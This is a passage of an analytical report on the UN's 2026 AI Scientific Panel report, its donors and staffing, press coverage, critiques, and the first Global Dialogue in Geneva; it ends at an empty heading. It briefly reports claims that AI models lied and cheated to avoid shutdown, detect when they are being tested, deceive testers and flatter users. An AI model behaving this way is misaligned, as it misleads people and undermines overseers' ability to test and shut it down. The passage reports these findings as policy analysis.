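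A copied disclaimer is trivial, but it shows how staff can affect a text without changing any finding. They supply templates, first drafts and lists of people to invite. Gill's office, for instance, drew up the invitation list for the Advisory Body's survey. The Advisory Body wrote its interim report in under two months and its final report in under three, and busy part-time members tend to rely more on staff when deadlines are that short.

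The Panel has a larger team and more explicit safeguards. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit, and they answered to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the agencies for industrial development and peace operations. The two from the human rights office may partly make up for the lack of lawyers among the members. As UN experts, Panel members must also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source.

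Dignum and her colleagues want a firmer separation because the UN digital office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy agenda. Gill, for example, helped write the 2024 recommendation for a scientific panel and now manages its support, so he has a professional interest in the panel's success. There is no public evidence that he or his staff changed a finding.

### Donors

Both bodies relied on donors. The Advisory Body thanked 14 donors, including the European Union, 11 national governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that came from a technology fortune. The Panel thanked four: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. All but Spain had also supported the Advisory Body.

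All but one of the 11 governments that paid for the Advisory Body, the Czech Republic, had a national among its members. The three governments that support the Panel also have nationals on it. This may only mean that countries with money for such projects also have well-known AI experts. But four of the Advisory Body's members held public office in donor countries (Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), so some advisers had close ties to donors.

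China and the United States funded neither body, and no government from Africa or Latin America appears on either list. The Panel warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries but depends on three rich governments and a private fund for funding. Dignum and her colleagues call this tension "awkward". Their article appeared in a publication whose editors disclosed that it also receives money from the Omidyar Network.

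*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason to check the Panel's treatment of both companies, but they do not establish that a donor influenced that treatment.

Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, leads LawZero, whose early donors included the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn, a former member of the Advisory Body. Bengio had been warning publicly about catastrophic risk for about two years before LawZero existed, so the money probably did not produce his views, but it may have given him more time and staff to promote them.

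The Panel could reduce these suspicions fairly easily by publishing its members' declarations of interests and the amounts and conditions of its donations, neither of which it has published. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings.

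## The scientific panel's first report, July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue. The panel's 40 members had first met in March, and they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The main text is a little under 40 pages and draws on 386 references. The members describe the report as a baseline, and their next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue in May 2027.

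Governments had told the Panel to synthesise existing research and leave policy recommendations to others. The members promised a "balanced" analysis, meaning one without a bias towards optimism or pessimism, and covered only what they considered some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. They call the report a "broad consensus", but it does not explain how they settled disagreements. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa describes the report as the minimum they all agree on. That is plausible for dangers without precedent, since 40 people will probably agree more easily on a harm that already has victims than on one that has never happened.

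The detailed findings fall into seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The report covers catastrophic risk mainly under security and governance, and none of its seven domains is only about that risk. A separate chapter presents eight headline findings that span the domains.

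The members wrote quickly and left some inconsistencies. In the summary, they write that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics section the same statistic covers only the United States and starts in 1940.

### What the Panel found on each priority

Half of the headline findings mainly concern the development framing, starting with who builds AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China has 15%, and the Panel finds that model development is almost as concentrated. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of notable models, so they made many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. But some bottlenecks are outside both countries. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced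 chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips, and each has at least 80% of its market.

The Panel also broadens the idea of the AI divide beyond access to include the capacity to influence how AI develops. That capacity requires computing infrastructure, skilled people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A health ministry could buy a chatbot subscription for every clinic and still be unable to inspect the model, correct its mistakes in the local language, or keep using it if the supplier withdrew.

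Such mistakes can be dangerous. Translation software has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

Access to AI can even do harm. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than those without AI, but worse when researchers tested them later. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the later disadvantage. In India, by contrast, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The Panel attributes the benefit partly to existing clinics that could treat the patients.

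The most striking evidence of present harms concerns children. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. The two figures are not comparable, because the charity counts only material its staff have assessed.

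The Panel also writes that about 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls. This figure probably applies only to pornographic deepfakes, since the Panel limits a similar claim to them elsewhere. Politicians are targets too. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries in the year to July 2024.

Another present harm is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides, including those of minors. Extra training by developers has also made models up to 51% more persuasive, and between 15% and 40% of the claims from such models were probably false.

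In its main statement on frontier catastrophic risk, the panel says that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It mentions novices who use AI for cyberattacks or biotechnology, and the lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It gives no probability or date.

The panel's evidence is strongest on cyberattacks. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The models helped defenders in these cases, but attackers could use the same skill. The panel's members are more cautious about biological and chemical weapons. They write that AI is lowering the expertise needed for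 engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

The report's sources on loss of control are thin. The Panel cites a 2024 review article for the claim that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and a 2015 paper for the claim that methods of keeping control "remain underdeveloped". The 2015 paper is too old to show what engineers can do in 2026. Both claims may well be right, however, and in September 2026 the Panel reported on an incident outside the laboratory that supports its concern.

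### The evidence dilemma

The Panel uses the evidence dilemma to explain why all of this is so hard to govern. With some details that Bengio added at the launch, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To regulate AI well, governments need evidence about what it does.
2. Good evidence takes time. Studies of AI's effect on jobs, for instance, take one or two years.
3. Companies keep improving their models in the meantime, so a new study often describes old technology.
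4. Developers hold much of the best data, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.
5. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so even a careful test may give a false picture.
6. Some mistakes are irreversible. Nobody can recall a model after its developer has released it for download.
7. Governments that wait for firm evidence may therefore act too late, while those that act now may get it wrong.

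The delay can matter a great deal. The Panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer during a one-year study, and 11 to 64 times longer during a two-year study.

In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Either the American decline is an early sign of something much bigger or the two labour markets work differently, and a minister who has to set a training budget this year must do so before knowing which.

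The Panel's figures on AI's capabilities were soon out of date too. They run to May 2026, which Ressa said at the launch already felt "like a while ago". The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents beat people when the work took up to two hours but did worse when it took eight. The members expected that agents would "soon" complete software tasks that take programmers days or weeks. By December 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Panel's examples from mathematics were a benchmark and a gold-medal performance in a contest for school students, but by December AI had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed for decades to settle.

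The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They describe three ways to get evidence sooner: tests in realistic settings, research into what goes on inside a model, and monitoring of models after release. Bengio advised decision-makers to choose policies that would work in several possible futures. Compulsory reporting of serious incidents is a good example, because it would be useful whether AI progress sped up or stopped next month. A ban on training larger models is a harder choice, because it would needlessly give up large benefits if the danger turned out to be small.

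The dilemma is a much weaker excuse for inaction on present harms. Governments do not need another study to know that people use AI to make images of child abuse. Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation in Southeast Asia, concluded from the report that the problem had always been a lack of political will, not of evidence. That seems right about abuse images and surveillance, but it is less convincing on loss of control, where experts still disagree about how likely a disaster is and what would prevent one.

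### Are equity and safety connected?

The Panel gives several reasons to think that the three priorities overlap. The clearest is that AI models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. People who speak those languages therefore get less protection, which is a matter of equity. The weakness could also endanger everyone else, because someone seeking dangerous instructions could deliberately ask in one of those languages. Better safeguards in a language such as Tigrinya would then also protect people who don't speak it.

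Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse. In the Panel's example, an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, which developers elsewhere may not think to test. The Panel's main source on unsafe answers dates from 2024, so newer models may be better, but the Panel also cites recent studies in which the gap in general performance between languages was not closing. The UN's own website offers the full report in English and French, but only the summary in the other four official UN languages.

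The Panel also argues that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse of AI, because they rely on foreign software and have fewer resources to limit the damage or recover. This is plausible, since a hospital without a security team will probably take longer to recover from a cyberattack. But in one place where the Panel makes this claim, it cites only a paper about a multilingual dataset of stereotypes, which is a different subject. The claim needs better evidence, such as figures on losses and recovery times in different countries.

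Some present harms and some frontier risks may also have a common cause. The Panel lists bias, sycophancy, deception and loss of control together as failures of alignment. Chatbots became sycophantic because people prefer answers that agree with them. A company that cannot train a chatbot to stop flattering a distressed teenager has some reason to doubt that it can train a far more capable system to obey a shutdown order. The comparison is limited, because flattery can be good for business and a company may not try very hard to remove it.

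At the launch, Bengio linked inequality between countries to the speed of AI progress. He said other countries can catch up with the leaders if capabilities level off soon, but if capabilities keep growing exponentially, the gap will probably widen, and so will the gap in economic and military power. He is also most worried that societies are unprepared if progress is fast. On this view, countries that fear dependence and scientists who fear loss of control have the same reason to watch how fast the leading companies are moving.

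The priorities can still conflict, most clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Developers in poorer countries can adjust these models to local crops or clinics and keep sensitive data in their own countries, and the original developer cannot cut off access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and in the Panel's comparison the original developer then has "almost none" of its ability to prevent misuse. A rule against releasing the most capable models might reduce catastrophic risk while making the AI divide worse.

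So governments could start with measures that serve several aims, such as safety testing in more languages and training people to evaluate models. They would still have to decide how capable open models should be allowed to be, a choice the Panel leaves to them.

### How much space each priority received

One simple way to compare the two UN reports is to sort their headline items by the priority they mainly serve. For *Governing AI for Humanity*, from 2024, these are the seven recommendations. For the *Preliminary Report*, they are the eight headline findings:

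- **Development:** few companies and countries build frontier models; AI's inputs and results are uneven across regions and languages; the AI divide is about influence as well as access; and AI needs supporting institutions to be useful.
- **Present harms:** AI can erode a society's shared sense of reality, and it is changing human rights, including children's rights.
- **Frontier catastrophic risk:** capabilities are growing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, and AI agents are a big change for governance.

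The page count below runs from the page where one finding starts to the page where the next one does.

| Priority | 2024 recommendations (of 7) | 2026 headline findings (of 8) | Pages on the 2026 findings (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Present harms | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Frontier catastrophic risk | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All three, or none in particular | 4 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, coverage of frontier risk grew between 2024 and 2026 but remained the smallest, while development received the most space in both reports. The treatment of loss of control also suggests growing attention to frontier risk. The Advisory Body did not include it in its list of risks, but the Panel put it first among the consequences of AI agents.

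The measure leaves out a lot. The first two columns count slightly different things, because recommendations propose action while findings describe the world. The finding about measurement matters for every kind of AI risk, and moving it to the last row would leave frontier risk with only one finding. Page counts also ignore severity and prominence. A short passage about a possible catastrophe can affect readers more than four pages on disinformation, and the finding about capabilities is the first of the eight.

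The count still helps in judging the complaint by Dignum and her colleagues, in Tech Policy Press, that the Panel neglects present harms in favour of catastrophic risk. Present harms get about twice as many pages as catastrophic risk in the headline findings. The complaint is more convincing as a criticism of the prominence given to present harms than of the space given to them.

### Headlines about catastrophe

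Some press coverage would give readers a very different idea of the report. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The story opened with the warning that there is no guarantee against catastrophic harm, gave one paragraph to countries that cannot assess advanced AI, and mentioned neither children nor human rights. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, presented the lack of a guarantee as the report's "startling conclusion". The Jerusalem Post garbled the same warning in its title, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*.

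The line about catastrophic harm comes from Bengio's statement in the press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), not from the report. In the report, the panel makes the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the main text, and "extinction" does not appear.

The UN, as well as journalists, contributed to the emphasis. Its press release quoted Bengio's statement first, then one in which Ressa mentioned risks "to our species". The UN's news service published Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), however, Guterres said that AI could be "the most powerful engine for development" and told governments not to wait, without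 mentioning catastrophe.

Catastrophe was a common headline, but other outlets led on different themes. The headlines *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) and *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (Massoud, 2026) were about the pace of AI. Xinhua listed the seven domains before it quoted Bengio. *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, by the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, emphasised inequality and investment. In a story about online abuse of women, UN News used the Panel's figure that 88% of leading AI researchers are male.

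### Does the report hide the people behind AI?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues in Tech Policy Press that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who make it. He compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", which it changed in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also leaves out "human-defined", but it describes AI systems as "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The Panel writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

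Salvaggio thinks this wording affects policy, especially in countries with no AI researchers to offer a different account. For instance, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". He replies that companies trained chatbots on human ratings, which rewarded flattery, and that executives then released them. A minister who thinks chatbots picked up sycophancy by themselves may ask how to protect users from it, while one who sees it as a product decision may ask who made that decision and whether they should pay for the harm. Salvaggio also objects that the Panel says almost nothing about the workers who label data and moderate content.

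The Panel's statements make it hard to argue that it overlooked human responsibility, and Salvaggio quotes some of them himself. In the section on human rights, the members write that design and deployment decisions are the "primary drivers of harm". They also write that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and they call for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems. At the launch, Bengio said that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

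Salvaggio's claim that the Panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour is also flawed, because developers can cause a behaviour without intending it. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even if nobody there wanted them to fail, and an investigator still has to describe how the brakes behave. Similarly, the Panel can report that a model deceived its testers and hold the developer responsible. The Panel's definition is still worse than the OECD's 2019 version, and the Panel could fix it next year by adding that people build these systems and set their objectives.

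### Other objections

Dignum and her colleagues point out that the Panel uses evidence inconsistently. Its members warn that companies design most of their own safety tests, but then rely on figures from developers or groups close to them. The account of Mythos, for example, cites Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which used it to find bugs in Firefox. The Panel could answer that it has no power to run tests and that some of its main figures, including the doubling time for software tasks, come from researchers outside the big companies. That would justify using the companies' figures, but the Panel should still have said how much weight they deserve.

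They also think that the Panel dwells on untested rules for frontier AI and neglects existing laws, such as the AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They worry that this will push governments into arbitrary action. Their example is an American export-control order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so it can illustrate the danger but can't be a result of the report. The Panel's members do write that most of the necessary instruments already exist, although they say little about how well any particular law works.

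Other critics think the Panel is too gentle with big companies. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the Panel condemns the concentration of AI while favouring AI's rapid spread. If a country builds its own data centre but fills it with Nvidia chips and runs OpenAI's models on a Microsoft cloud, it has more AI but not necessarily more control. The Global Fund on AI, which the Panel mentions as possible help, could increase this dependence if technology companies supply much of the fund's computing power.

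The Panel itself warns that countries with access to foreign models may lose "practical control", and suggests that coalitions of countries could pool their resources. But McNeil is right that wider use and less dependence are separate goals. A government might reasonably accept some dependence to get a medical tool that works now, but it should know it is doing so.

Manushya Foundation goes further and says the Panel is afraid of the word "ownership". It notes that the members call the question of who will capture AI's profits unresolved but never answer it. It also thinks the harm from companion chatbots will continue as long as companies profit from keeping people talking. In its view, the Panel was redundant from the start because UNESCO and the ITU already cover the same subjects.

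Part of the answer is that the Panel was banned from making recommendations, so it could not have called for breaking up companies or removing the profit motive even if every member had wanted to. Also, nobody knows yet who will capture most of the future gains. But the ban does not cover facts, so the members could have reported who owns the leading companies and how those companies earn money from companion chatbots.

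In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) gives the report a much friendlier reading. It praises the panel's members for placing the global South "at the center of governance" and for avoiding a simple choice between restricting AI and encouraging it. It also welcomes the attention to Chinese open-weight models. It lists subjects that deserve more work, including public computing power, independent testing, tax and social security, and export controls on chips.

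Someone mainly worried about human extinction would also object that the Panel warns of catastrophe without indicating how likely it is, how bad it could be or when it might happen. The Panel gave more detail on AI's effect on economic growth, even though forecasts vary by about a factor of ten. It reported the range, explained some of the assumptions behind it and gave the median from a large survey of experts. The members could say that estimates of catastrophic risk vary too much for a consensus report, but they could have presented the published surveys in the same way without endorsing any of the numbers.

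## The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, a convention centre in Geneva. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, who represent El Salvador and Estonia at the UN in New York, co-chaired it. The secretariat came from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, as the United Nations (2026) announced in June.

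In the six months before the meeting, governments and other groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. "Safety" can mean protecting children as well as keeping control of AI agents, so ranking it first is not the same as ranking frontier catastrophic risk first. One way to judge the meeting's results is to check whose ranking they resemble.

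### Four themes in two days

Governments had given the Dialogue seven topics, which the co-chairs combined into four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Each theme had its own session, led by a minister and someone from outside government. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the sessions ran two at a time, with safety and human rights at the same time on the second morning. A country with only one official there had to choose between them.

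In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The Dialogue was better than that, as plenary speeches by governments took up three and a half of the nearly 15 hours on the programme, and companies, academics and campaigners also spoke.

Speakers still had little time to answer one another. Jovan Kurbalija, who co-led the session on divides, counted 43 speakers and 12,084 words in three hours, or about 280 words each. His figures appear in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a machine transcript of the second afternoon. In the same transcript, the American statement stops mid-sentence, and the co-chairs apologise to governments that did not get to speak.

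### Who came

Published attendance figures differ by almost a factor of two, probably mainly because some sources count registrations and others count people who took part. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 "registered participants" from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 member states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries but omits the word "registered".

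The main figures in the co-chairs' later written summary are all lower than those given at the closing ceremony, as one would expect if some people registered but did not attend. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries and more than 1,000 outside organisations took part, and over 3,000 people attended, including more than 60 ministers.

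A third set of figures, harder to explain, comes from Tammsaar, who told a meeting of rights groups on 8 July that 2,200 participants from over 100 countries had taken part. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and human rights groups, recorded the figures in its *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The 2,200 may be the people who attended in Geneva, since others followed online, but nobody has confirmed this.

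The figure of 163 countries is the best measure of how universal the Dialogue was, because the UN now uses it on its website. In 2024 the Advisory Body found that 118 states were party to none of seven major AI initiatives. Only about 30 member states were missing from Geneva, so more than 80 of those 118 must have sent a delegation.

Linda Bonyo, who runs the African organisation Lawyers Hub and co-led the human rights session, said that visa refusals had kept out several participants, including a worker from the AI industry. Her session had discussed such workers without hearing from any of them. She also said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get there, while some others had spent only €200. She gave no source for these amounts, but it is hard to dispute that a meeting in Switzerland costs African participants more to attend than some others.

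### What speakers asked for

Guterres opened the Dialogue with four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the safety session, recalled the next day that he had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them.

Most governments were more interested in capacity. Twenty-seven speakers, nearly all ministers or senior officials, spoke in the plenary segment on the second afternoon. About half asked for help with infrastructure, skills or money, and none made loss of control their main subject. Germany came fairly close, with a call for AI that is safe by design and a plan for a national institute to evaluate advanced systems.

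The South Centre, a research organisation that belongs to developing countries, made one of the more pointed requests, asking governments to implement the commitments they had already made, "backed by financing & measurable progress" (South Centre, 2026). This demand is useful because anyone can check later whether governments have met it, which is much harder to do with an appeal for "inclusive AI".

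Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister gave probably the best argument for it. He said his country lacks reliable energy, affordable data and trained people but is expected to meet the same standards as everyone else, so it must "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". For example, a ministry without auditors would benefit little from a rule requiring it to audit its AI systems.

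The slogan is less convincing as a rule for companies, and Indonesia does not seem to apply it to them. Hafid also described a 2025 regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk platforms. Indonesia imposed it without waiting to close its AI divide, and platforms had reportedly deactivated 5 million accounts under it in five months.

Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a former member of the Advisory Body, put frontier safety first. He argued as follows:

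1. The leading companies now use their own AI to speed up the development of AI.
2. This gives the systems more autonomy, which makes them more useful but also harder to control.
3. The heads of these companies say they would like to slow down, but commercial and geopolitical competition prevents it.
4. Governments should therefore cooperate to create international pressure for a safe pace.

Tallinn also argued that this would not harm poorer countries. In his view, most of the danger comes from making AI more capable, while most of the benefits come from spreading the AI that already exists, so a farmer in Malawi would lose little if companies took longer over their next model. He added that countries without the expertise to assess advanced AI are exposed to its risks anyway.

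This is a good reply to the charge that frontier safety distracts from development, but it oversimplifies. Some benefits depend on newer models, for instance in languages that older models handle badly, and much of the harm to children that the Panel described comes from the spread of existing AI. Tallinn's proposal also depends on cooperation from the countries where the leading companies are based.

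One of those countries had rejected international pressure the same afternoon. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke mainly about adopting AI and exporting American technology. On security, she said that voluntary cooperation between companies and governments is the only approach that is agile enough, because companies know the state of AI and where it is heading and governments do not. Tallinn was also concerned about how much more companies know, but he saw it as a reason for outside pressure.

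Austria wanted to go much further than the United States or Indonesia. Its state secretary called for a binding global framework and said, "Good intentions do not stop harm. Rules do." To show that this was feasible, he pointed out that 27 European countries had quickly agreed on a charter on digital sovereignty. That is weak evidence for a global agreement, since EU members already share a parliament, a court and a large body of law.

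Other discussions of extreme risk took place outside the main programme. The Red Cross and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted one on a possible global compact, where researchers launched a study of policies in the United States, China, the EU and five other countries. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the study found common ground on testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents. The plenary could reasonably have discussed any of these three areas.

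### The Co-Chairs' Summary

On the opening day, a reporter asked whether the meeting would end with a joint statement or anything else concrete. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López mentioned the AI Partnerships Hub, a voluntary platform that lists projects already under way, and the Co-Chairs' Summary. The summary and the Panel's report are meant to be the basis for the "common understandings" that governments will discuss in 2027. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, so it does not bind any government.

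It was published by early September, about two months after the meeting. Civil society groups were still making suggestions for it on 31 July, and CADE used the word "finally" in its headline about the publication. The delay probably did little harm, because the co-chairs for 2027 did not take over until October.

López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. These areas correspond roughly to the four themes. The table also shows which topics from Resolution 79/325 went into each theme, according to the United Nations' explanation before the meeting.

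| Theme | Topics from Resolution 79/325 | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential |
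| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatibility between countries' rules | No one can govern AI alone, so cooperation should lead to "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout AI's life cycle |

Of the topics in the third row, the areas of convergence include compatibility between countries' rules but not safe systems. None of the four areas includes frontier systems, loss of control or AI agents, and the only reference to risk in general is that people should weigh opportunities against it. Human oversight is also missing, although it scored highly in the consultations.

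Speakers had, however, raised these subjects. In her report from the safety session, Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes, said that someone must remain responsible as AI agents gain autonomy, and that countries should share ways of reporting incidents. Guterres and Tallinn had spoken about frontier systems in plenary.

The American and Austrian speeches suggest that governments disagreed about safety, which may be why the co-chairs left it out. But governments also disagree about who should pay for AI capacity, and on that subject the co-chairs wrote that investment is essential without saying who should provide it. They could have written an equally general sentence on safety, for example that people should always be able to stop an AI system. Few delegations would probably have objected.

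More likely, the co-chairs emphasised development because governments had made it the Dialogue's purpose. Either way, the areas of convergence are much closer to the governments' ranking, which put capacity-building first, than to everyone else's. Any subject missing from those areas will need a new sponsor in 2027.

Present harms received more attention, but mainly harms to children. Before the meeting, more than 120 organisations and experts had urged governments to ban manipulative practices and to require proof, before release, that AI systems likely to affect children are safe, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge. The co-chairs then singled out children in their summary but did not mention a ban or a duty to prove safety.

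Five civil society coalitions had hoped for much more. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for AI development and to acknowledge that human rights law already applies to AI. They also wanted the summary to list uses of AI that governments should prohibit or suspend, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and uses that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

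None of these requests appears among the areas of convergence, where the co-chairs wrote only that human rights "must be considered". In the coalitions' list, rights groups put weapons of mass destruction next to surveillance. People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe want the same rule on these weapons.

### Talk without commitments?

Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, wrote one of the more thorough critiques, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They give the co-chairs credit for their consultations. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs had also asked participants what the Dialogue could add to existing forums, instead of assuming it would add something.

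Their main criticism is that the Dialogue cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms that speakers described, so another forum for describing them has limited use. They also think participants said too little about who causes the harms, whether companies that build dangerous systems or governments that use AI against their own citizens.

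Aneja and Gupta also object to what they call techno-developmentalism, the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They see it in the order of the themes, which put opportunities and divides before safety and rights. The order seems to be weak evidence, since the programme gave safety and rights three hours each and the other themes only two each. (Kurbalija remembered three hours for his.) But many speakers did make this assumption. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which sells AI, warned that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI and only 15% in the global South, and he treated the gap as a problem to solve.

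The co-chairs' phrase about building capacity and not only access addresses part of this objection, but not whether a particular health or education ministry should spend its money on AI at all. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's meeting on 8 July made the same point, suggesting that better training or a change in how an institution works may be a better solution.

Participants at that meeting also found the discussion of human rights weaker than they had hoped, and some called the earlier consultations "more monologue than dialogue". They wanted to know how the organisers had chosen contributors and used their input. Summarising the whole day's events, the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) concluded that the UN had created platforms for exchange but had not moved from including affected communities symbolically to giving them real influence.

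Experts at a Brookings event on 23 July were a little more positive. Several described the Dialogue as a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the next steps unclear, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership. Tanner and colleagues do not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether the optimists had helped to organise the meeting.

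Aneja and Gupta write of the "absence of the United States", which is slightly overstated, since Strickland attended. Their description of the American role as peripheral seems right. Tanner and colleagues describe it as participation "at the working level". Participants at Brookings agreed that more American engagement would improve the prospects of any international forum.

A defender of the Dialogue could reply that governments got what they had asked for. In August 2025 they had postponed any attempt at common understandings until 2027, so López and Tammsaar had no mandate to seek commitments. They could still bring people together, and they did so on a larger scale than any earlier meeting on AI governance. For dozens of governments, it was the first discussion of AI in which they had the same standing as the United States and China.

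This is a decent argument, and the lack of a treaty does not make the meeting a failure. But the organisers had set a higher standard. In April, López said the aim was to produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Guterres evidently did not think participation was enough either, since ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that he told participants to "turn global participation into global action".

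Attendance also shows only that a government was present, not that it influenced anything, which makes the turnout of 163 countries a real but modest result so far. Better evidence of influence would be a passage in the 2027 text that came from a country outside the earlier AI summits and that the leading AI powers had not already wanted.

Waiting does more harm on some problems than on others. Aneja and Gupta suggest separating questions that need more discussion from harms that are already well documented, and setting clear expectations for companies and governments on those harms. This is probably the most useful proposal made about the Dialogue, because it would free time for unsettled questions, such as how to verify that a frontier model is safe.

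### New York, May 2027

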